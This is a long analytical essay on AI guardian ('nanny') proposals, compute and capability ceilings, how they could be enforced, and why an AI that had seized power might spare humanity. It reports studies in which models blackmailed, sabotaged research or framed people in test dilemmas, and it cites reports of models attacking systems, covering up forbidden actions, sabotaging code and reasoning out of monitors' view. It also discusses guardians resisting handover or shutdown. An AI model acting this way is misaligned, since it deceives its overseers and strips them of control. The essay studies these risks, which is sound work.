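| Keeping the goals through repeated redesign | Must solve | Mostly avoids |
| Staying ahead of everyone else's research without becoming much more intelligent | Does not arise | Must solve |
| Giving up power on time to a suitable successor | Does not arise | Must solve |

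Goertzel's argument holds only if the problem of repeated redesign is much harder than the others. That may be true, but the AI nanny also has two problems of its own.

The nanny's level of intelligence makes the objection stronger. When asked how the nanny would recognise a rival more intelligent than itself in time to stop it, Goertzel compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. This is a reasonable answer, since the chimps are unlikely to build anything without the supervisor noticing, but they also could not check the supervisor's work. Turchin, in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, objects that a machine this far above humans would be a superintelligence anyway, and that nobody knows how to control even a mild one.

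Goertzel's case for building a nanny first may not require the nanny to be *much* easier to get right than a superintelligence. Suppose that a superintelligence built today has a 20% chance of turning out well, and that 200 years of research would raise this to 80%. Building the nanny first is then the better choice if the nanny has more than a 25% chance of working, because 25% of 80% is 20%. If the research would raise the chance only to 40%, the nanny must have more than a 50% chance of working. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right that a nanny is about as hard to get right as a superintelligence, the nanny also has a 20% chance, and building it first lowers the overall chance to 16% even if the research raises the superintelligence's chance to 80%.

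These figures are invented, and in them a failed nanny is no better than a failed superintelligence. They also leave out the option of building neither, for example under a treaty.

### Weaker guardians

If the nanny's intelligence is the problem, one response is to build a less intelligent guardian. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of guardian. The simplest is a surveillance network that has little intelligence but can enforce a ban on self-improving AI. The second is an AI that relies more on a vast store of data than on reasoning, the third is a network of narrow AIs acting as police, and the fourth is Goertzel's nanny. They hope for something in between that is strong enough to control dangerous research but weak enough for people to control.

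Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, develops the police version. A narrow AI is good at one kind of task, as a chess program is, and has no general intelligence that could run out of control. Turchin thought the likeliest builder was an intelligence agency in the United States or China, since these already have money, data, mathematicians and nuclear weapons behind them. The plan has four steps:

1. The agency gains a decisive advantage over every other power, and knows that it has one.
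2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It sets up global surveillance to find unauthorised AI research and other dangers.
4. It bans advanced AI altogether, or develops it slowly by some safe path.

It is hard to be sure of having the advantage. The United States had nuclear superiority in the late 1940s, but in 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, and the Americans could not be sure how far the Soviets had got. Turchin therefore wanted the advantage to be in information. In the Second World War, British codebreakers could read German messages, and they could tell that Germany had no comparable ability because it did not switch to harder codes. Turchin expected any such lead to last a year at most.

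He did not recommend the plan and wrote that there was nothing good about it. The agency could start a world war if it overestimated its lead. If it succeeded, it could become a totalitarian government or, more mundanely, a corrupt one concerned with next year's profits. Even then, the original problem might return, because a world government without advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, and one that built advanced AI would have to work out how to control it.

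So the narrow version replaces an AI that people may not be able to trust with an unelected group of people who may be no better. It also has no equivalent of Goertzel's 200-year limit. And it assumes that narrow AI will stay ahead of general AI for long enough to be decisive. That assumption looks weaker now, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that can write software, do mathematics and act as agents.

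Turchin's other candidate is a human upload. An upload would already have human values, so nobody would need to write them down. It would also struggle to improve itself, because it would consist of about 10¹⁵ bytes of messy code and have only a human-sized working memory. Running it a thousand times faster would raise its performance only by roughly the logarithm of a thousand. Its builders could choose someone with years of training in moral philosophy and AI safety who was content to exist as many copies.

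Turchin lists about as many drawbacks as advantages. An upload might be power-hungry, biased or moody. Without a body or friends, it might become mentally ill, and it might reasonably see itself as a prisoner or a slave. The technology was also far behind, since researchers had spent decades failing to simulate the tiny brain of a nematode worm.

Stepping down would be a particular problem for a nanny made from an uploaded human mind. Turchin notes that most humans would rather not be switched off when a task is finished. Goertzel defended the nanny by arguing that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, but an upload would have human psychology, so this defence would not apply.

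### The handover

Goertzel's AI nanny would step down by handing control to a more intelligent AI, and people would be independent only if that AI let them be. He chose the metaphor deliberately, but it doesn't fit this handover, because a human nanny leaves children to run their own lives once they grow up. The goal specifies nothing about the successor except its intelligence. The bar on unpopular acts might stop the nanny from handing the world to a dreadful successor, but only if the nanny could tell it was dreadful.

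Someone would also have to build the successor while the nanny was preventing people from building anything like it. In the 2004 version, the Steward would do this research itself, slowly, with selected human scientists. Goertzel did not say who would select them. Any move towards the Singularity would need the agreement of both the Steward and the vast majority of humans. Either side could therefore block it, and a machine built to keep things as they are might do so for ever.

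The 2011 version replaced joint agreement with a date for ceding control. A date prevents the nanny from repeatedly deciding that humanity is not ready yet, but it applies whether or not humanity is ready. Goertzel suggested that if nobody knew how to build a trustworthy successor after 200 years, people could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control.

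The nanny would have a mandate to cede control by the deadline and a strong inhibition against changing its mandates, but it is not obvious how the handover would work. If the only available successor was dangerous, obeying the mandate might be a disaster. If most people wanted the nanny to stay in power, staying might be the right decision, but it would show that the deadline was not binding.

Even Goertzel seems to have read the goal of ceding control "within 200 years" in two ways. The wording would allow a handover after 20 years if a good successor was ready, but when he answered the objection about waiting another 180 years, he accepted that people would have to wait.

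A nanny could misinterpret its instructions in much worse ways. Suppose it decided that its mandate to abolish involuntary death covered accidents, and closed every mountain to climbers. Climbers would complain that they had accepted the risk. The nanny is supposed to be open-minded about such complaints, but only when they come from "intelligent, thoughtful humans", and it might not count climbers among them. Goertzel admitted that the nanny could misread any of its instructions, including the one to be open-minded, and that he had no perfect solution. He wanted people to get a feel for the machine before giving it too much power.

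He replied only "Oops" to another question, about what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

The designers could deal with this by keeping a secret override, but then they would rule the world. Goertzel thought they would have a good reason not to keep one, because anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. He preferred an open, international and democratic project, which would make a secret override less likely. An override under public control might be better than a secret one or none at all, but governments would have to agree on who could use it.

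### Would the goals hold?

The nanny can be trusted to step down only if it keeps the goals it was built with. Goertzel was not worried about that, because he saw no reason for an AI built to pursue certain goals to start changing them, or to become selfish or greedy. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applied mainly to AIs competing with rough equals, and that the nanny would not face any such competitors.

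He was probably right that an AI would have little reason to change its goals, since changing them would usually make it less likely to achieve the original ones. But this reasoning applies to bad goals as well as good ones. It also does not fully answer Omohundro, because power is useful even without competitors. A nanny that cared slightly more about abolishing disease than about its deadline would have a reason to stay in power.

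Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made a related proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He suggested giving AI "maternal instincts", because a baby's control over its mother was the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Like Goertzel, he expected the arrangement to be stable once it existed, since a caring mother would not want to stop caring. Unlike a nanny, a mother has no contract with an end date, and Hinton's proposal does not include a handover. He said he did not know how to build such instincts into an AI.

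Goertzel thought he knew roughly how to make an AI nanny step down. He expected the first advanced AIs to have explicit goals that their designers could write in, but conceded that this might be much harder if the designers had only a weak understanding of how the system represented things. Developers of today's AIs have only that weak understanding, so they cannot simply write in a rule about stepping down in year 200. The practical question is therefore whether values learned in training hold in situations that the training did not include.

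Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, mostly with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They put the model in fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve a goal. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

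Even that improvement was partly misleading, because training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it. The worst case would be a nanny that passed its tests, received its robots, and then met a situation nobody had thought to test.

The researchers got better results by training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas, without putting the model in any dilemma itself. This matched the best earlier result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later training. This is fairly good news for Goertzel,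 since it suggests that an AI can learn reasons that apply beyond the cases it has seen.

Less encouragingly, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may depend on playing the character of Claude. A nanny running the world's factories would have a very different role from a chatbot, and that behaviour might not carry over.

Other results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt to shape a model's values with documents. The effects tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. The makers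 of a future AI nanny therefore could not tell what it valued just by watching it learn to behave well.

The best evidence on the other side is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents looked for ways to fix ten faults in a model, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who each had up to eight hours. But people already knew how to measure these faults, and nobody has a benchmark for whether an AI will give up control of the world after two centuries.

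Researchers at Anthropic, whose models feature in several of these studies, do not think the problem is solved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) judged most current language models pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AIs had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes case studies in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

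None of these models is a guardian, and none has had 200 years of further research, so the studies do not show that a nanny's goals would fail. But they undermine Goertzel's assumption that a nanny would have the goals its designers intended. His argument that it would keep those goals depends on that assumption.

Checking is also getting harder. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers are trying to inspect the model's internal activity instead. Goertzel relied on thoughtful people to point out the mistake if the nanny misread its mandate. To do that before the damage was done, they would need some way to see how the nanny understood its goals.

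## Where would a technology ceiling be set, and how could it be enforced?

Goertzel would have let his AI nanny decide which technologies were too dangerous. Most people who have proposed a technology ceiling wanted humans to set it in advance. They have disagreed about whether it should limit whole fields of research, particular uses of a technology, the equipment people work with, or the computing that goes into an AI. That choice largely determines what enforcers have to watch.

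### Fields, uses and equipment

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for the broadest ceiling in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because people could misuse them without large factories or rare materials. He proposed "relinquishment", in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

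Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally, partly because they were hard to create but easy to copy once created, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for about two decades after signing it.

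Joy expected the new technologies to be harder to police, because companies were developing them for ordinary commercial reasons. It is harder to verify that people have stopped forbidden work the more it resembles legitimate work. A laboratory that modifies viruses to deliver gene therapy, for instance, may look much like one that modifies them to kill. Joy accepted that inspectors would have to look inside companies and computer networks, that people would lose some privacy, and that scientists would need the courage to report colleagues.

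Kurzweil wanted a narrower limit than Joy did. Under his "fine-grained relinquishment", nanotechnology would go ahead, but engineers would agree never to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. He thought banning whole fields would drive the work underground, to people with fewer scruples. Society gives up much less under a narrow ban, but inspectors have a harder job because they have to let the field grow and still find any forbidden machines in it.

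Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) to build the limit into the equipment. Researchers would do risky experiments inside tiny sealed laboratories that let out data but not physical material, and that destroyed their contents if anyone forced them open. Nobody would need to watch the researchers, as long as no unsealed equipment existed elsewhere. The idea does not transfer well to AI, because an AI is itself data and a laboratory that lets data out would not contain it.

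Drexler also proposed "active shields", defensive machines that would work like an immune system and destroy dangerous replicators wherever they appeared. Shields would not depend on anyone obeying a ban. Joy objected that a shield might malfunction and attack the living world, much as the immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. He also doubted that anyone could build such shields in time. Guardian AIs might malfunction in a similar way, since they too would have to tell attackers from everyone else.

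### Counting operations

A ceiling on AI is easier to define for now because the most capable systems need an enormous amount of computing. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two caps on computing. One limits the total computing used to produce any AI output, including training and operation, to 10²⁷ floating-point operations. The other limits an AI's running speed to 10²⁰ operations a second. Companies would have to report any model above 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ a second.

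The cap on total computation was higher than any AI had reached by March 2025, and it is 1,000 times the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The hypothetical town with 1,000 H100 chips would be roughly at Aguirre's reporting threshold for speed. Its chips would take about 63 years to reach the cap of 10²⁷ useful operations, compared with 23 days to reach the treaty's limit.

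Aguirre could set a high cap because he meant it only as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and relied on other rules below it. Developers of AIs that are at once very capable, general and autonomous would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Regulators would also demand more evidence of safety for more capable systems.

Enforcement would start with chips. One company makes the machines that etch the most advanced ones, and another manufactures the vast majority of them. Aguirre points out that chips can carry security features like those that let Apple lock a stolen phone. A chip might work only with a licence that expires after a certain number of operations, or connect only to other chips on an approved list. It could also reveal its approximate location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a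 coded message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

Aguirre concluded that a global cap would need the cooperation of a handful of large companies but no mass surveillance. He thought existing chips had the hardware for a first version. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) was less confident and wanted governments to fund research on chip monitoring, because the technology had to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

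### If the dangerous thing were easy to make

Aguirre's plan relies on scarcity. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen without it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

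Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that found out early could close the physics departments, but some of the students it shut out would wonder what the secret was and work it out. It could then try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and broken glass would lie around for years. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, and the police raid homes and execute offenders on the spot.

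The hypothesis itself is more general. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
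- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade. Bostrom did not try to prove the hypothesis, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

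Bostrom argued that protection against every black ball that an individual could use would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some cases would have to start before anyone made the invention. As an extreme illustration, the paper describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor them. Bostrom treated this protection as one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against the danger of tyranny. Critics have sometimes missed the distinction between giving a reason for surveillance and endorsing it overall. When a reader of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* pointed it out, the essay's author admitted to having been "a little sloppy".

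Another critical essay, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is reassuring only while the technology is hard to use. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would destroy a city if they could. If one person in 100,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the chance that anyone has both is under 1%. If one person in 20 has the skill, about 40 people have both.

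How easily a ceiling on AI could be enforced depends largely on whether dangerous AI requires something hard to obtain, like uranium, or only common materials, like glass. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so for now it is more like uranium.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

A cap on computing may not keep dangerous systems out of reach, because researchers keep finding methods that achieve the same result with less computing. Suppose a dangerous system needs 1,000 times as much computing as the cap allows, and the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level every year. The system would need 111 times the cap after two years and 1.4 times after six. It would come within the cap after about 6.3 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 3).

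Barnett gives estimates of the historical rate that range from threefold to sixtyfold. Aguirre cites a rate of 2.5-fold for image recognition. The table shows how many years a fixed cap would last at these rates, and at tenfold for comparison.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | If the system needs 100 times the cap | If it needs 1,000 times the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
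| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Making the initial cap ten times lower gives only about two more years at the threefold rate and seven more months at the sixtyfold rate.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The estimate is of improvement on tasks, not of how fast the computing needed is falling, so it cannot go straight into the table. But if better methods were also arriving at twice the old pace, the computing needed would fall ninefold a year instead of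 threefold, and the cap in the example would last 3.1 years.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap each year. If the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations fell threefold a year, then after five years a single H100 chip could reach it in about three months, and after ten years in under ten hours. Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips, including some in home computers.

Governments could instead restrict research into better methods, as the draft treaty also would. Barnett thinks this would probably be necessary if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. It would bring back the difficulties of Joy's relinquishment, because the ceiling would then cover knowledge as well as hardware. Inspectors might track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can meaningfully advance the most capable AI, so a government might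 struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. This safeguard would no longer work if an AI could do the research itself.

Another weakness of a cap on training is that some models perform better when they spend longer on a problem. Aguirre's caps cover both training and operation, so they at least partly address this.

### Losing the ability to impose a ceiling

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had a different name when Yudkowsky and Atkins developed their case for the Sysop there. *The Closing Window* is about whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to.

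Barnett lists 15 developments that could make this harder or impossible. Governments might lose track of the chips, or training might come to need too few of them for a cap to work. Somebody might build a dangerous model. Politics might also get in the way, for instance if the economy came to depend on ever better AI, or if the United States and China went to war. Barnett considers four of these developments reversible, such as states refusing inspections. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a dangerous model and progress in algorithms, since people can't be made to forget a method.

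Once trained, a dangerous model is hard to undo because running it takes far less hardware than training it, and a few chips may be enough. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines. A country that deleted every copy could still not prove this to its rivals. A cap on training would come too late, so inspectors would have to watch every group of chips that could run the model.

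Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. He wants them to track AI chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, require developers to report what their models can do, and start talking to rival governments. These steps would not halt AI development, and Barnett expects them to cost relatively little.

The case for tracking chips is strong because almost any AI policy would need it and most computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. It is less clear that the world can still avoid creating a dangerous model as Barnett defines one, because his definition includes models that can substantially help people develop a directly harmful AI. METR's estimate suggests that current models already speed up AI research a good deal. If that counts as substantial help, one of the five nearly irreversible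 developments has already happened.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 the American politicians Sanders and Casar proposed a ceiling that humans would impose on themselves. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building advanced systems and get approval before releasing them to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

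In March, Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a simpler ceiling: a U.S. Senate bill (2026) to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The halt would be easy to enforce because building sites that large are hard to hide, but companies could keep improving AI in their existing data centres.

The September bill limits what an AI can do. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) reported that the bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years,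 and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

A ceiling on abilities applies however little computing a system uses, so better algorithms do not weaken it. But developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then copies exist. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would work only if the agency found every copy and the superintelligence did not resist. Reviewing developers' plans in advance might help, but officials would have to predict a model's abilities from those plans.

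Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. The bill's sponsors had said that current models can automate AI research and hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list of precursors. The ban would cover owning and funding such systems as well as developing them. Representative Greg Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but on a literal reading it sets the ceiling below what current AI can do. Enforcing that would mean taking existing systems out of use, which is much harder than preventing new ones.

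Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would take effect even before any were reached.

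The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors unveiled it. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. Congress could repeal either law, so people would at least have a way to lift this ceiling.

### Inspectors, police and guardians

None of these ceilings enforces itself, and the choice of enforcer affects which ceilings are practical.

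| Enforcer | What it must observe | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty inspectors | Chip factories, large data centres and leading researchers | Small groups, and sites that states refuse to open |
| Human police | What individuals and small groups are doing, in real time | Their own government's secret projects, and work they do not understand |
| Guardian AI | Computers, laboratories, factories and possibly all research | Its own mistakes, and rivals that it fails to recognise |

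Inspectors have the best record, at least with large objects. The START treaties let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. Barnett sees this as a precedent, though he doubts that today's leaders would accept such intrusive checks on AI unless they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. Military data centres would be especially hard to inspect, because a state may refuse to let a rival in even if it is hiding nothing. One advantage of a treaty is that governments watch one another, so no single enforcer has unchecked power.

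Inspectors can't visit every home, so the police would have to enforce a ceiling on technology that a few people could use. This would be a huge task, but it might be feasible. Suppose software watched all eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each day. That would produce eight million false alarms a day, and if each officer could clear 20 a day, the job would take 400,000 officers. Many countries' armed forces combined have more people than that, so cost may not be the obstacle. But the police work for governments, and are unlikely to arrest government officials for running a secret laboratory. This is partly why Bostrom thought a vulnerable world would need stronger global governance as well as preventive policing.

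A guardian AI with the worldwide surveillance of Goertzel's AI nanny could watch both governments and individuals. It might also allow people more technology than a treaty would, because human inspectors who cannot tell a safe experiment from a dangerous one must either forbid both or take the risk. A guardian that understood the research could stop a single experiment and let the rest of a virology laboratory's work continue, which is roughly the ceiling Kurzweil wanted.

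But the guardian would have to be above the ceiling. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban it, since an AI able to police the whole world could presumably also disempower humanity. People living under the guardian would find it hard to check its decisions, because doing so would often require knowledge the guardian withheld. It might forbid research into how to inspect or switch off a guardian as dangerous, and from its own point of view it might be right. An AI that had seized power could give the same explanation for a ceiling that protected only itself. If the town's hospital wanted to develop a vaccine and the guardian refused, the doctors might never find out whether the vaccine would have endangered the public, the guardian, or no one.

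## Why might an AI that had taken power leave humans a reserve?

People who write about reserves are mostly making predictions, and hardly anyone proposes a reserve as a goal. The predictions usually start from the idea that a ruling AI could spare humanity while giving up almost nothing.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimated how much an AI would give up by sparing humans. He considered an AI that holds effectively all power and wants to expand its industry as fast as it can, first on Earth and then in space. If it made no effort to spare humans, its factories would kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans.

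Accommodating humans would mainly delay the AI's expansion. Building shelters and moving everyone into them would probably delay it by less than a month. Leaving Earth in good condition and doing more of the growth elsewhere in the Solar System would probably delay it by less than a year.

Delay matters because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, says an AI from Earth could still colonise about 4 billion galaxies, and thinks it would lose one for every few years of delay. If it lost one every three years, a year's delay would lose it a third of a galaxy, or one part in 12 billion of the total. This fits Greenblatt's estimate that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

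A very weak motive could therefore be enough to save people, though Greenblatt lists some exceptions. The AI might be so impatient that a month now matters more to it than any number of distant galaxies. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that whichever one stopped to build shelters would lose. Or the AI might never act on the motive, since people and organisations rarely get round to low-priority tasks, even those that need very few resources.

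### From a small motive to a forecast

Greenblatt made a forecast based on this, in what he called low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. All his figures are for the case where a misaligned AI has already taken over.

He put the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive is not enough at about 20%. This gives about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. The odds of survival improve a little because the motive might be large and the AI might not want to expand quickly. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

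The AI might also want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Greenblatt thought this added a 4% chance of extinction. The AI might kill people to take power, too, especially if it was fairly weak and humans still had some chance of stopping it. If industrial expansion did not wipe everyone out, he expected the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance that it killed them all.

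Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. Greenblatt estimated that about 35% of people would die in the other 75% of cases, which adds roughly another 25% of humanity to the expected toll, for a total of about half of everyone alive. This is an average across outcomes, so the most likely toll could be higher or lower.

A reply to Greenblatt's notes puts much more of the probability on the two extremes, where almost everyone survives or almost everyone dies. Across futures with and without an AI takeover, it gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people and only an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and cases in which a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo. If an AI does take over, the expected death toll is about 89% of people.

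The reply is that people would fight back as the oceans heated up, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to protect people fairly well until they fail, and then deaths rise very fast. An AI able to kill four billion people could probably kill eight billion, so it would need an unusually precise mix of power and restraint to stop halfway.

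The point about fighting back is weaker if the AI holds all the power, as in Greenblatt's definition of a takeover, because people would have little left to fight with. The point about stopping halfway seems right, and Greenblatt thought a takeover might kill most people or almost nobody.

The forecast depends most on whether the AI would care about humans at all. Greenblatt put the chance that it would care at least a little at 85%, but one reader of Greenblatt's notes put it at no more than 10% to 15%. With Greenblatt's other figures unchanged, the chance that the AI would care a little and that this would be enough falls to at most 12%. In later discussion, Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic and raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%.

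### Where a motive might come from

Training might give the AI some concern for people. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies then train them to be considerate. Nesov thinks this might give an AI roughly the attitude humans would have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not let the octopuses die out if saving them took almost no resources and carried no risk.

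Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, made a similar case in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He argued elsewhere that humans are the only known example of a highly intelligent mind, and that they care at least a little about weaker creatures. It would be surprising if we could be confident that AIs trained on human writing would care a million times less.

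One example is not much evidence, and companies train AIs very differently from how evolution shaped humans. The experiments on Claude and other models suggest that values learned in training carry over only inconsistently to new situations. But the argument depends on only a very small part of those values carrying over.

Greenblatt gave trade more weight than kindness, roughly 60 to 40. In the simplest version of the trade argument, an AI spreading through space might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. The AI would not need to think this likely, because keeping humans alive would take so few of its resources.

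Another version, acausal trade, does not require the two sides to meet or communicate. Each predicts what the other would do, and does something the other wants because it expects the same in return. Suppose humans in some other branch of the universe have kept control of their AI. They might devote a little of their wealth to the goals of AIs that spare humans in other branches. An AI that predicted this would have a reason to spare people here.

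Christiano mentions a related trick. A civilisation could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had won would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these ideas. Even if they work, the buyers would want different things. Some might pay for living people with their freedom intact, and others might prefer a frozen copy of humanity as a curiosity. An AI that stored everyone as data could sell to a wider range of buyers.

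An AI might also spare humans to show other powerful AIs that it could be trusted, an idea raised in the comments on an essay by Yudkowsky. Someone replied that humans could not retaliate, so sparing them would be weak evidence of how the AI would treat an equal, though killing its makers might still look bad.

Curiosity is a less promising motive, because an AI that wanted to study humanity might be satisfied with records or prefer to run experiments. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss the idea in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the most plausible survival story they know of is that an AI keeps records of humans and sells a copy to distant aliens, who run digital people for their own purposes.

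*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* casts doubt on the hope that an AI would conserve humans as people conserve nature. It describes the human wish to preserve nature as an odd drive that happened to develop in one species, and predicts that an AI would have odd drives of its own.

### Sunlight, horses and a second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would not leave them alone. It could burn living things for energy. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would make Earth freeze. Even if it needed none of this energy, it would have a reason not to leave people alone, because they had just built one superintelligence and might build another.

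Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning the living matter on a square metre of Earth yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Christiano called this a rounding error compared with the damage that fast industrial growth would do to the climate. He thought people were more likely to die because AIs were fighting one another, because a weak AI found killing them useful, or because an AI had some other plan for Earth.

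*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because doing so would take a tiny share of the Sun's energy. Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that left a gap for Earth in its Dyson sphere would lose that fraction of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to $77 out of the roughly $170 billion that the French billionaire Bernard Arnault then had, an amount Arnault does not give to everyone who wants it.

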